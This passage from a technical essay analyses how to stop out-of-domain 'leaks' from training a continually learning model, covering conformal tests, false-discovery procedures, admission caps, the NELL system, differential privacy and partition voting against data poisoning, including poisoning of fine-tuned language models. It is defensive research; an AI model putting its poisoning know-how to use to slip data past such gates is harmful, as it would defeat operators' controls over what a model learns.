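The simplest response is to stop updating the learner, which can keep serving users while reviewers investigate. This prevents further leaks from affecting the model but doesn't undo the effect of earlier ones. To undo that, the operator has to restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) from before the excess began.

The checkpoint has to be older than the average detection delay. In the first example, the simple estimate of the delay was 47,500 accepted inputs, but the alarm takes longer than that in about 40% of runs. Going back 130,000 accepted inputs would be enough in about 90% of runs. If the learner trains on 1,000 inputs at a time, that is 130 updates. When a new bettor starts at every reviewed input, the starting point of the bettor that triggers the alarm also gives a rough estimate of when the excess began. The time reviewers take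 to label inputs adds to all these delays.

A rollback discards a lot of good training, since more than 99% of those 130,000 inputs were in-domain. An operator who has stored the inputs can filter them again with a stricter threshold and retrain on what remains. If the learner replays old examples, the operator also has to remove the suspect ones from the replay store, or the restored model will train on the same leaks again.

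The gate needs a new threshold before updates resume, because the old one allowed the excess false acceptances. Vishwakarma and colleagues' restart is a cautious way to find one. At a base rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, the learner would receive no new training data until experts had labelled about 35,400 more inputs.

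## What conformal guarantees cover and what they leave out

A sequential test raises an alarm only after leaks have occurred. Conformal methods set the gate's threshold beforehand, using the rank of a new input's score among the scores of known examples. They work with any score, however the scores are distributed, but they assume that the new input is exchangeable with the examples, so that its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Their guarantee depends on whether the examples are in-domain or out-of-domain.

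### Two tests with opposite guarantees

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the usual test for outliers. The operator sets aside n in-domain examples that played no part in training the score. With higher scores for inputs that look more like the domain, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p_in(x) = (1 + number of in-domain examples scoring no higher than x) / (n + 1).

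If x is in-domain, the chance that this p-value is 5% or less is at most 5%. With 999 examples, a gate with a 5% cutoff rejects x when 49 or fewer of them score as low as x or lower. In-domain inputs then pass at least 95% of the time, but β could be anything, as with any threshold set only on in-domain data.

This direction suits people who have to follow up on every alarm. In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) apply a related method to prompts sent to language models, with harmless prompts as the reference set. They report that it finds more outliers than earlier methods, even with few reference examples. Their guarantee limits the share of harmless prompts among those flagged, but it doesn't limit the malicious prompts that go unflagged, which are the equivalent of leaks.

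To limit leaks, the operator has to reverse the test and calibrate it on m out-of-domain examples:

p_out(x) = (1 + number of out-of-domain examples scoring at least as high as x) / (m + 1).

The gate accepts x only if p_out is at or below the chosen limit on β. If x is out-of-domain and exchangeable with the m examples, the chance of accepting it is at most that limit, however poor the score is. A poor score makes the gate reject more in-domain inputs. With the normal scores used earlier, a gate with a limit of 0.1% accepts about 82% of in-domain inputs when the out-of-domain mean is 0 and about 2% when it is 3.

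The lowest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), which occurs when x scores above every example. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 out-of-domain examples, and a limit of 0.001%, which allows one expected leak in the running example, needs 99,999. Because the conformal guarantee is weaker, it needs about a third as many examples as the rule of three, which requires 300,000 clean tests for the same β.

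### One calibration set for the whole run

The guarantee on β holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues call this marginal validity, and point out that it may not satisfy someone who has only one calibration set and many inputs to test.

The size of the problem follows from the ranking. With 999 examples and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest of the 999 scores, and β is the share of all out-of-domain inputs that score above it. This share exceeds x only if all 999 examples happened to fall in the lower 1 − x of the distribution, which has probability

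(1 − x)^999.

Across calibration sets, β follows a Beta(1, 999) distribution. Its mean is 0.1% and its median is 0.07%, so most operators do better than promised. But about one calibration set in twenty gives a β of 0.3% or more, and an operator with one of these sets should expect at least 300 leaks in the running example, rather than 100. The excess doesn't average out over a long deployment, because the same threshold applies to every input.

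Bates and colleagues prove that when two inputs from the calibrated distribution are tested against the same m calibration examples, their p-values have a correlation of 1/(m + 2). With 999 examples, the correlation is only 1/1,001, but the stream contains 100,000 out-of-domain inputs. The earlier formula for correlated errors therefore puts the variance of the leak total at about 101 times its value under independence. The standard deviation rises from 10 leaks to about 100.

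Ranks also give the chance of any particular number of leaks. Let S be the number of out-of-domain inputs in the stream, and suppose the gate accepts only inputs that score above all m examples. At least k leaks occur exactly when the k highest scores among all S + m out-of-domain inputs belong to the stream. For small k, the probability is about

(S / (S + m))^k.

The table applies this to the running example, where S is 100,000.

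| Out-of-domain examples | Average β | Expected leaks | Chance of any leak | Leaks reached in about one run in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.1% | 100 | 99% | 300 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 31 |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 1,900,000 | 0.00005% | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |

A gate with a known β of 0.001% would have a 63% chance of at least one leak. Here the chance is 50%, because more of the expected leaks fall in runs with an unlucky calibration set. An operator who wants a 95% chance of no leaks needs 1.9 million calibration examples.

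More calibration examples also make a fixed limit more dependable. To keep the average β at 0.1% with 9,999 examples, the gate accepts an input if no more than nine of them score at least as high as the input. One calibration set in twenty then gives 157 or more expected leaks. With 99,999 examples and the same average β, one set in twenty gives 117 or more.

An operator can instead ask for a threshold that is safe for 95% of calibration sets. Accepting only inputs that score higher than all 2,995 calibration examples keeps β below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Keeping β below 0.001% requires about 300,000 examples. This is the rule of three again, because no calibration example passes a threshold set above all of them.

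Operators who look at the scores before choosing a threshold need even more data. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for every threshold at once, except with a small probability δ over the choice of calibration set. They call this calibration-conditional validity. With m calibration examples, one of their adjustments raises the lowest possible p-value from about 1/m to about 2 ln(1/δ)/m. With δ = 5%, the new minimum is about 6/m, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 6,000 examples.

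Shared calibration data can also invalidate tests on whole batches. Suppose an operator tests whether a batch contains any out-of-distribution inputs by combining its in-domain p-values with Fisher's method, a standard formula for pooling independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples, if the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction.

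### Limiting the share of leaks

A limit on β applies to each out-of-domain input. Other methods limit the contamination share, which is the fraction of accepted inputs that are leaks. Statisticians call this fraction in a single run the false discovery proportion, and its average over repeated runs the false discovery rate.

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, picks items whose unknown outcome probably meets a requirement. For a gate, the requirement is that the input is in-domain. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) describes the method's two stages, which turn scores into conformal p-values and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Given N inputs and a limit q on the expected share of accepted inputs that are out-of-domain, the procedure sorts the p-values p_out from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value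 is at most qk/N, and accepts the k inputs with the lowest values.

The cutoff is qk/N because, if all N inputs were out-of-domain, about N × qk/N = qk of them would have p-values that low, which is a share q of the k accepted. When only a fraction π is out-of-domain, the false discovery rate is at most πq, as Bates and colleagues confirm for conformal p-values.

In the running example, a limit of 0.1% therefore produces an average share of only about 0.001%, or 94 leaks, provided the score is good enough to keep a at 95%. The p-value threshold is about 0.094%. The gate needs at least 1,063 examples to reach it, because with 999 no p-value can be that low and the gate would accept nothing.

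Storey's correction, a common refinement, estimates the base rate of out-of-domain inputs and uses the part of the false discovery allowance that would otherwise go unused. Out-of-domain inputs have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in-domain inputs mostly have very low ones. So if 50,000 p-values are above 0.5, there are probably about 100,000 out-of-domain inputs. The procedure can then raise its p-value threshold about a hundredfold, to 9.4%. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate still stays within 0.1%, but the gate can now accept the full 9,400 out-of-domain inputs that this limit allows, a hundred times as many as before.

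This is an improvement for somebody screening drug candidates, because it finds more good candidates at an error rate they have already accepted, but it can do a lot of harm for somebody confining a learner.

The average share of false acceptances can also differ from the share in an operator's single deployment. Zhu and Simeone let the user choose how many items to accept after seeing the data, and they estimate the false discovery proportion for each choice. Their method guarantees that the ratio of the true proportion to the estimate averages at most 1. The chance that the true proportion is at least ten times the estimate is therefore at most 10%, which is a weak guarantee for a single run.

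They compare their method with bounds on the realised proportion that hold with high probability for all thresholds at once. If the operator knows a maximum for S, the rank formula gives a simple bound of this kind. With 2,995 examples and at most 100,000 outsiders in the stream, the chance of more than 100 leaks is about 5%. This bound limits the realised total directly, unlike a limit on a share.

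### Deciding on each input as it arrives

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it accepts anything, but a learner that updates every few hours can't wait for the end of the deployment. Online procedures use only past results to choose a level α_t for the t-th input, and accept the input if its p-value is at most α_t.

Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, start from LORD++, a widely used procedure that keeps the sum of all levels so far within q times the number of accepted inputs. Each level is the most that one out-of-domain input can add to the expected number of leaks. LORD++ charges for every input, because it doesn't know which are out-of-domain. Lu and colleagues use labels that arrive after the decision to cancel some of those charges. For a gate, their procedure works as follows:

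1. Compute p_out for the new input.
2. Collect any labels that have arrived for earlier inputs.
3. Add up the levels spent on inputs known to be out-of-domain and on those still unlabelled. Levels spent on inputs known to be in-domain no longer count.
4. Choose α_t so that the total, including α_t, is at most q times the number of accepted inputs.
5. Accept the input if p_out is at most α_t.

The labels may arrive late and may cover only the accepted inputs. Lu and colleagues report that feedback substantially increases the number of correct selections in simulations and on real data.

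As with Storey's correction, the extra acceptances can include many more leaks. Without labels, the average level in the running example is about 0.094%, which allows 94 leaks. If reviewers label everything, the levels for the 99% of inputs that are in-domain no longer count, and the average level can rise to 9.4%, which allows 9,400 leaks. If they label only 1% of accepted inputs, the levels would rise by about 1% in relative terms. An operator who wants feedback to reduce leaks should use it to correct the threshold or remove leaks from stored data, rather than to loosen the gate.

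LORD++ also requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. The p-values for near-copies of an input from one user may not meet that condition, so many recent methods use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the input is out-of-domain. If it is, the chance that the e-value reaches 1/α_t is at most α_t, by Markov's inequality. A simple conformal e-value equals m + 1 if the input scores above all m out-of-domain examples and 0 otherwise.

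Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound*, improve on a procedure called e-LOND, which remains valid under any dependence between the e-values. It sets

α_t = q·γ_t·(R + 1),

where R is the number of inputs accepted so far and the weights γ_t are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. It accepts an input whose e-value is at least 1/α_t.

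Protection against any dependence makes it hard for inputs to pass the gate. For 10 million inputs, weights proportional to 1/t add up to 1 if the t-th input's weight is about 1/(16.7t). With q = 0.1%, the first input then needs an e-value of about 16,700. An operator with 19,999 out-of-domain examples can get e-values of up to 20,000, so the first input may pass. If the gate rejects it, the second needs 33,400 and each later input needs more, so the gate never accepts anything.

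*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term α-death for a related problem, in which a procedure runs out of error budget. Its own procedure spends a chosen fraction of the remaining budget on each input and scales the level up with the number of inputs already accepted. The paper recommends starting with a fraction on the order of one divided by the length of the run. If the fraction is exactly 1 in 10 million, the first level in the running example is 1 in 10 billion, which a conformal e-value could reach only with about 10 billion examples.

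A learner that stores its inputs can avoid the problem by accepting them later. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an online version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that can go back and accept inputs it passed over. Suppose the operator has 99,999 examples and gives all 10 million inputs equal weight. The gate would accept nothing until 100,000 inputs had scored above every example, and then it would accept them all together. It would let in about one leak over the whole run, but with the normal scores it would also lose about 60% of in-domain inputs.

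The table compares the procedures when each has a limit of 0.1% on the share, assuming that the score always keeps a at 95%.

| Procedure | Highest average β | Leaks in 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| e-LOND with weights proportional to 1/t | 0.006% | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, or LORD++ without labels | 0.094% | 94 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg with Storey's correction, or online with every label | 9.4% | 9,400 |

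Xu, Fischer and Ramdas also use a stricter criterion than the ordinary false discovery rate. They take the highest false discovery proportion reached in each run and limit its average over repeated runs. If that average is at most 0.1%, the chance that leaks ever make up 1% of accepted inputs is at most 10%. This share counts everything accepted since the start, so a late burst of leaks might barely raise it.

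### When future outsiders differ from the examples

All these guarantees assume that future out-of-domain inputs are exchangeable with the ones in the calibration set. Collecting more examples doesn't make that assumption true.

Suppose the threshold is 3.09, which gives a β of 0.1% when out-of-domain scores are normal with mean 0. If 1,000 of the 100,000 out-of-domain inputs in the stream are of a new kind whose scores have mean 3, the gate accepts about 464 of them, in addition to the 99 leaks from the familiar kinds. With a threshold set for one expected leak, the gate still accepts about 103 of the same 1,000 inputs.

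A gradual change has a similar effect. If the mean score of all outsiders drifts from 0 to 0.5, β rises from 0.1% to 0.48%, and if the mean reaches 1, β rises to 1.8%. Storey's correction makes this worse. Outsiders that score high have low p-values and look in-domain, so the estimated base rate of outsiders falls while the gate is failing, and the procedure loosens the threshold further.

Updates to the learner can break exchangeability even if the stream doesn't change. When a gate scores inputs with the learner's network, the operator has to rescore the calibration examples after each update, which takes little compute. But if the network has trained on leaked contracts, it may score new contracts higher than the calibration contracts, which it never trained on. A separate frozen gate avoids this problem.

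Clustering reduces the effective number of examples. Sun and colleagues study grouped data, such as patients from different hospitals. They assume exchangeability only within each group and between whole groups, and they combine an e-value from the within-group comparison with one from the between-group comparison. The between-group comparison uses one known example from each other group, so its e-value can't exceed the number of groups. If 1,000 out-of-domain examples come from ten users, comparing a new input across users can give an e-value of at most 10. This supports a limit of 10% on β, whereas 1,000 unrelated examples would support a limit of about 0.1%.

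The method also requires that the order in which groups appear not depend on the content of the data. A user who finds an input that passes the gate and then submits many variations of it violates this condition.

The gate's decisions can distort the calibration set too. Suppose an operator starts with 999 examples, sets the threshold at the highest score, and later adds 9,000 outsiders that the gate rejected. The new examples all score below the threshold, so the gate is no stricter, but the p-value of an input above the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Sun and colleagues avoid this by adding every outsider that feedback reveals, whether or not the procedure selected it. At a gate, that means reviewing accepted inputs as well as rejected ones.

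A conformal prediction set is a set of labels meant to contain the correct one with a stated probability. It loses this guarantee if the system uses it only for inputs that passed a selection rule. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) calibrates the set using only the reorderings of the data that would have led to the same selection decision. This restores the guarantee for any selection rule, including one that depends on the order of earlier inputs. The method could help a learner that assigns its own labels to accepted inputs, but it still requires the stream to be exchangeable before selection.

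Weighting the examples can restore some of the guarantee if the operator knows how the out-of-domain inputs have changed. Lee, Popov and Ren extend their method to a known shift in the reference distribution. In a gate, each out-of-domain example would be weighted by how much more or less common inputs like it have become. If the mean score shifted from 0 to 1, 999 weighted examples would count as only about 370 (37%). Weighting can't help with a kind of input that has no examples. Estimating the weights also requires a sample of the new out-of-domain inputs, which the operator lacks.

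Adaptive methods do without exchangeability by correcting the threshold after each mistake. *Adaptive conformal inference*, a method by Gibbs and Candès, could work at a gate as follows. After each out-of-domain input, the operator raises the threshold by 0.999η if the gate accepted it and lowers it by 0.001η if the gate rejected it, where η is a chosen step size. Adding up all the changes gives

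number of leaks = 0.001 × S + (final threshold − initial threshold) / η.

If out-of-distribution inputs become harder to recognise and the threshold has to rise by 2 standard deviations, a step size of 0.01 allows 200 false acceptances on top of the usual 100. A step size of 0.1 allows only 20 extra, but each false acceptance then moves the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation.

This identity holds however the outsiders change, but the method has two disadvantages for confinement. It requires a record of every leak, so reviewers have to check everything the gate accepts. It also keeps lowering the threshold until leaks appear, even if a stricter gate would have had little downside. Zheng and Jin add that adaptive methods for selected inputs give only long-run guarantees, and that the results of their experiments on drug discovery data could be sensitive to the chosen settings.

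### What no gate can promise

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in general, no method can work against every outsider without out-of-domain examples. They count out-of-distribution detection as learnable if a method's expected error approaches that of the best available detector as the number of in-domain examples grows. The same rate of improvement has to apply to every combination of in-domain and out-of-domain distributions under consideration.

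If every combination is possible, detection isn't learnable with any useful set of detectors. One reason is that in-domain and outsider scores can overlap. With normal scores centred on 4 and 0, accepting everything avoids all mistakes on in-domain inputs and rejecting everything avoids all mistakes on outsiders, but no threshold does both. The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate, which can't be determined from in-domain examples. To work for every base rate, a method would have to accept nearly everything when outsiders are rare and reject nearly everything when they are common, after seeing the same examples.

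Even a guarantee that β alone is low, whatever the outsiders' distribution, would force the gate to reject almost all in-domain inputs. Outsiders could have the same distribution as in-domain inputs, in which case β would equal a. A gate that guaranteed a β of at most 0.1% for every outsider distribution could therefore accept at most 0.1% of in-domain inputs.

Fang and colleagues show that detection remains unlearnable for many common sets of detectors even if in-domain and out-of-distribution inputs never overlap. These sets include ordinary neural networks when the number of possible inputs is infinite. A finite sample leaves gaps between the in-domain examples, and an unseen input in a gap could be either in-domain or out-of-distribution. The training data would be identical in both cases.

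Detection becomes learnable under narrower assumptions. Fang and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible in-domain distributions, it is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, one detector comes close to the lowest possible error on in-domain inputs and on every kind of outsider that might accompany them. They expect detection to work for images when outsiders differ clearly in both subject and style. The benchmark results fit that expectation, since one detector had a β of 0.40% on plant photographs and about 70% on the hardest near set.

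These theorems are consistent with the reversed conformal test, which uses out-of-domain examples and limits β only for inputs like them. They mean that an operator has to specify which out-of-domain inputs a leak budget covers, and needs evidence beyond the in-domain data that the stream contains no others.

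## Limiting how much is admitted and how much it can change

An operator who can't rule out new kinds of out-of-domain input can still limit the harm from such input without a better detector. The learner can train on only some of the inputs the gate accepts, and the training method can restrict how much a few inputs change the learner.

### Caps on admission

If the learner trains on M accepted inputs per period, picked at random, an average of Mc of them are leaks, where c is the contamination share. In the running example, a cap of 1 million inputs for the whole run lowers the expected leaks from 100 to 11 with the strict gate and from 60,000 to 6,300 with the benchmark-like gate. The cap doesn't change c, because it removes the same fraction of leaks and clean inputs. It therefore helps a learner that accumulates facts, but does not reduce the long-run error of a running average. With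 a cap, growth in traffic no longer increases the expected number of leaks, but a rise in the base rate still does.

Taking the highest-scoring inputs instead of a random selection can also lower the share. The table uses the normally distributed scores from earlier sections, with an in-domain mean of 4 and a threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain inputs.

| Mean score of out-of-domain inputs | Leaks in a random million | Leaks in the top-scoring million |
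|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | under 0.01 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 1,140 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 38,300 |

In the last row, the gate gives outsiders higher scores than typical in-domain inputs, so choosing by score selects the outsiders first. An operator can't tell from the scores alone which row applies.

The top-scoring inputs are also the least useful for training the learner. In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) worked on models for slaughterhouse robots, which have to keep adapting as conditions change. They measured the distance from each new 3D scan to the nearest training example in a network's internal representation, and found that the network's error rose with that distance. They add the distant scans to the training set and leave out the close ones, which contribute too little. Their threshold can depend on how many scans people have time to label. A cap that keeps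 only the highest-scoring inputs would favor the close ones instead, so random selection is usually the better default.

When leaks arrive in clusters, the system should cap how many inputs it admits from each source. In the earlier extreme case of 100 groups of 1,000 near-copies, a limit of 10 inputs per group lowers the strict gate's expected leaks from 100 to 1. The chance of having any leak stays the same, but each accepted group adds 10 leaks instead of 1,000. The limit excludes little useful data if the copies are nearly identical, but more if a heavy user supplies varied in-domain work. An attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

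A per-topic cap helps when inputs from many users fall into the same blind spot in the gate. If a learner picked up a topic after five examples, as supposed earlier, the operator could cap each topic at four inputs until a reviewer confirmed that the topic was in-domain. New in-domain topics would then have to wait for a reviewer. The system would also need a reliable way to group inputs by topic, and a contract pasted into a coding session might be grouped with the code.

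### A learner with a cap that rarely applied

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL, an early system that trained on its own output and limited how much it admitted. NELL read web pages around the clock to collect facts, such as which phrases name cities or which athletes play for which teams. Four components proposed candidate facts, and a fifth part promoted the best-supported ones to beliefs. The components then retrained on the beliefs. In each round, NELL could promote at most 250 facts for each of its 123 categories and 55 relations. Mitchell's slides on the project (2010) present this limit as part of an approximation in which the program considers a gradually growing set of possible facts.

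NELL completed 66 rounds in 67 days. Judges then checked 100 random facts from each third of the run.

| Rounds | Facts promoted | Estimated precision | Implied false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

With samples of 100, each precision could be off by six to ten percentage points, but the decline is much larger. Carlson and colleagues say precision fell because the easiest facts came first and because mistakes led the program to make more mistakes, but they didn't measure how much each contributed. The program never withdrew a belief, so an early error could keep affecting later training.

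The cap did little to prevent this. It allowed up to 44,500 promotions per round, but the average was about 3,700, and Carlson and colleagues report that the program rarely reached the limit for any category or relation. The worst category in their detailed sample was card games, where casino spam produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Its precision fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero in a sample of 25, while its promotions rose to 2,472 in the last third, which is still only 112 per round.

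A limit of 25 facts per round would have kept card games to 550 in the last third. But it would also have reduced promotions in the city category, which promoted 196 facts per round in the first third at 92% precision. A uniform cap restricts productive and failing categories alike, so an operator would do better to lower the cap wherever sampled precision falls.

In this run, people approved or rejected the inference rules that one component proposed, which took a few minutes after every ten rounds. Carlson and colleagues planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. At ten seconds per fact, a person could use 15 minutes to check 90 of the 3,700 facts promoted each day, or 2.4%. Carlson and colleagues therefore suggest asking people about the patterns the program uses to extract facts, since rejecting one bad pattern prevents all the errors it would have produced.

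### Schedules with a finite total

If a cap falls fast enough, it can keep the lifetime total of leaks finite. That total is the sum of M_t·c_t over all periods t. The table shows four schedules applied to the strict gate, each starting with 1 million admitted inputs in the first month.

| Inputs admitted in month t | In month 24 | In month 120 | Leaks in ten years | Leaks if it runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
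| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1,276 | no limit |
| 1 million / t | 41,700 | 8,300 | 57 | no limit |
| 10% fewer each month | 88,600 | 4 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 million / t² | 1,700 | 69 | 17 | 17 |

The total under the second schedule has no finite limit, but it would take about 570 years to reach 100 leaks. Over a realistic lifespan, the number of leaks matters more than whether the sum converges.

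All three falling schedules prevent most of the learning. Over ten years, the second admits 5.4 million inputs instead of 120 million. The third admits 10 million, but it admits nearly all of them in the first few years. If a new family of malware appeared in year eight, a detector on the third schedule could learn almost nothing about it.

Lowering c instead would avoid that loss, but nobody could verify that the operator had done it. If c fell in proportion to 1/t², only about 1 in 1.4 billion accepted inputs could be a leak by month 120. By the rule of three, confirming this would require labeling about 4 billion accepted inputs and finding no leaks.

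### Quarantine and a second check

An operator can also hold accepted inputs in quarantine before the learner trains on them. If an alarm goes off while they are held, the operator can delete the suspect inputs before they affect the model. The quarantine would have to hold about 130,000 accepted inputs to outlast most of the alarm delays calculated earlier for the benchmark-like gate. The learner would therefore train on older data, which wouldn't suit a rapid training cycle like Cursor's.

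Randomly reviewing 1% of accepted inputs during quarantine leaves 99% of the leaks in place. Checking all 9.4 million accepted inputs in the running example would take about 26,000 hours at ten seconds each. Reviewing a small sample can trigger an alarm, but removing most leaks requires a second automatic check that examines every input or selects inputs for reviewers.

If the second check misses a share s of leaks and its errors are independent of the gate's, the number of leaks falls from L to Ls. If a share h of the leaks comes from blind spots common to both, and the second check misses all of those, the number left is

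L[h + (1 − h)s].

For the strict gate's 100 leaks, this gives:

| Share of leaks in common blind spots | Second check misses 10% of the others | Second check misses 1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 19 | 11 |
| 50% | 55 | 50.5 |
| 90% | 91 | 90 |

When half the leaks are in blind spots that both checks share, making the second check ten times as good prevents only four or five more leaks. The operator gains more from a check that works differently, such as one based on an input's sender or file type rather than another network's score.

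The NELL program shows how two checks can come to share a blind spot. Its designers wanted components with uncorrelated errors, and more than one component supported over half of its beliefs. But one component, starting from the true belief that cookies are baked goods, learned to treat the pattern "X are enabled in" as evidence that X is a baked good, and so proposed "persistent cookies", which are browser files. A second component, which looked at word forms and trained on the same beliefs, gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted the proposal. A domain gate and a second check could fail together in the same way if both retrain on accepted inputs.

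### Smaller updates

The operator can instead assume that some leaks will occur and limit their effect. The simplest method is clipping, which limits the length of each input's gradient (the parameter change computed from that input) to a maximum G. If the learner averages B gradients and multiplies the result by a learning rate η, one input directly moves the parameters by at most ηG/B, and k leaks directly move them by at most kηG/B.

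This bound is a poor measure of what the model has learned, since a small change in the parameters may be enough to store a fact. It also omits the leak's effect on later updates, which start from parameters the leak has already changed. Clipping and a low learning rate also slow learning from unusual clean inputs.

A guarantee still requires some limit on each input. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that convergence cannot be guaranteed if an attacker can poison a fixed fraction of a learner's tasks with unlimited noise or shifted patterns. For frequent attacks with bounded noise, it derives settings for regularisation (penalties that constrain the parameters) that make the learner less sensitive.

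*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* bounds an adaptive attacker's average success over an unlimited run, given the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and any added noise. The operator can choose settings that keep both the ordinary error and this bound low. In tests on image classification and predicting how people rate chatbot answers, every attack tested did less damage than the bound allowed.

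The bound depends on the share of inputs that are poisoned, so it doesn't give a tolerable number of leaks. That share ranged from 1% to 5% in the image tests, and it is lower for both gates in the running example. But the published calculations cover only linear classifiers and estimating an average, and the bound for deep networks remains future work.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one training input multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. It does this by adding random noise during or after training. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, point out that the same property limits poisoning. Applying the definition k times shows that k poisoned inputs multiply the probability of any outcome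 by at most e^(kε).

For a gated learner, the outcome could be passing a test of forbidden knowledge. Suppose the model would pass with a probability of 1 in a million if there were no leaks, and ε is 0.1. With 10 leaks, the probability is at most 2.7 in a million. With 100, it could be as high as 2.2%. With 139 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability. At ε = 1, this happens at 14 leaks.

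Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker version, which allows an additional probability δ for each changed input. These additions also grow with the number of leaks. With ε = 0.1 and a δ of 1 in a million, the bound at 100 leaks rises from 2.2% to about 23%. Ma and colleagues also show that an attacker facing the weaker version might fully achieve a goal with a finite number of poisoned inputs, which the strict version rules out.

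To keep the increase in probability below tenfold, ε has to be at most 0.023 for 100 leaks and 0.00004 for 60,000. The noise needed for such a small ε would also interfere with wanted learning, because the guarantee applies equally to leaks and clean inputs. If 100 leaks can't raise the probability of a forbidden skill more than tenfold, then 100 clean examples can't do so for a new in-domain skill either. Differential privacy is therefore a poor fit for a learner that needs to learn new things from few examples.

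Actual protection may be better than these limits suggest. When Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner, the attacks worked once they could change enough inputs, but did less damage than the theory allows. It isn't clear whether the theory overestimates the possible damage or the attacks were too weak. Replay weakens the guarantee, though. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) finds that certificates for a common private training method, which clips gradients and adds noise to them, weaken with more passes over the data.

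### Voting across partitions

A third method lets each falsely accepted input affect only one of many models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. An added input changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, no set of k bad inputs can change the result, because each can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With P models the lead is at most P votes, so the guarantee always covers fewer than P/2 bad inputs.

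The table gives the number of added or removed training images for which at least half of the test images were still provably correct.

| Task | Training images | Models | Bad images tolerated | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
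| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

Adding models helps only if each can still learn from its smaller part of the data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models lowered the individual models' accuracy from 56% to 35%. The models then agreed less often, so the vote was less accurate and tolerated fewer bad images.

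Levine and Feizi also tested a version that assumes an attacker can change only labels. With 1,000 models it tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, at 89% accuracy. All the models in that version learn from the same unlabelled images, so it wouldn't limit the effect of a leak, which adds an unwanted input as well as a possibly wrong label.

The method works better when a good model already exists and each part only has to adjust it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters to choose software tools, each on 100 of 50,000 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the group choose a particular wrong tool. The group was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. They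 don't compare it with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the loss in accuracy from splitting the data isn't known. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove the delay.

Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies of another small model on human preferences between chatbot answers. With one corrupted example, plain voting guaranteed that the first token of the answer would not change for 95% of prompts. With nine, this fell to 46%, and the guaranteed part of an answer averaged half a token.

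Attacks people actually use do less harm than the worst case. Ghitu and Wicker used a published attack to corrupt 10% of the preference data, far more than their certificates cover. It succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model and at most 6% against the group. Accidental leaks should usually do even less harm, since nobody has chosen them to flip votes.

Partitioning also makes it harder for facts to accumulate. If all 100 of the strict gate's leaks concerned one topic, 1,000 models would receive an average of 0.1 each, and it would be very unlikely that any of them received five. Clean inputs are divided the same way, so the group would also miss rare in-domain topics. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* implies that this trade-off is hard to improve on. If the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible, voting tolerates as many bad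 inputs as any method could, up to a constant factor.

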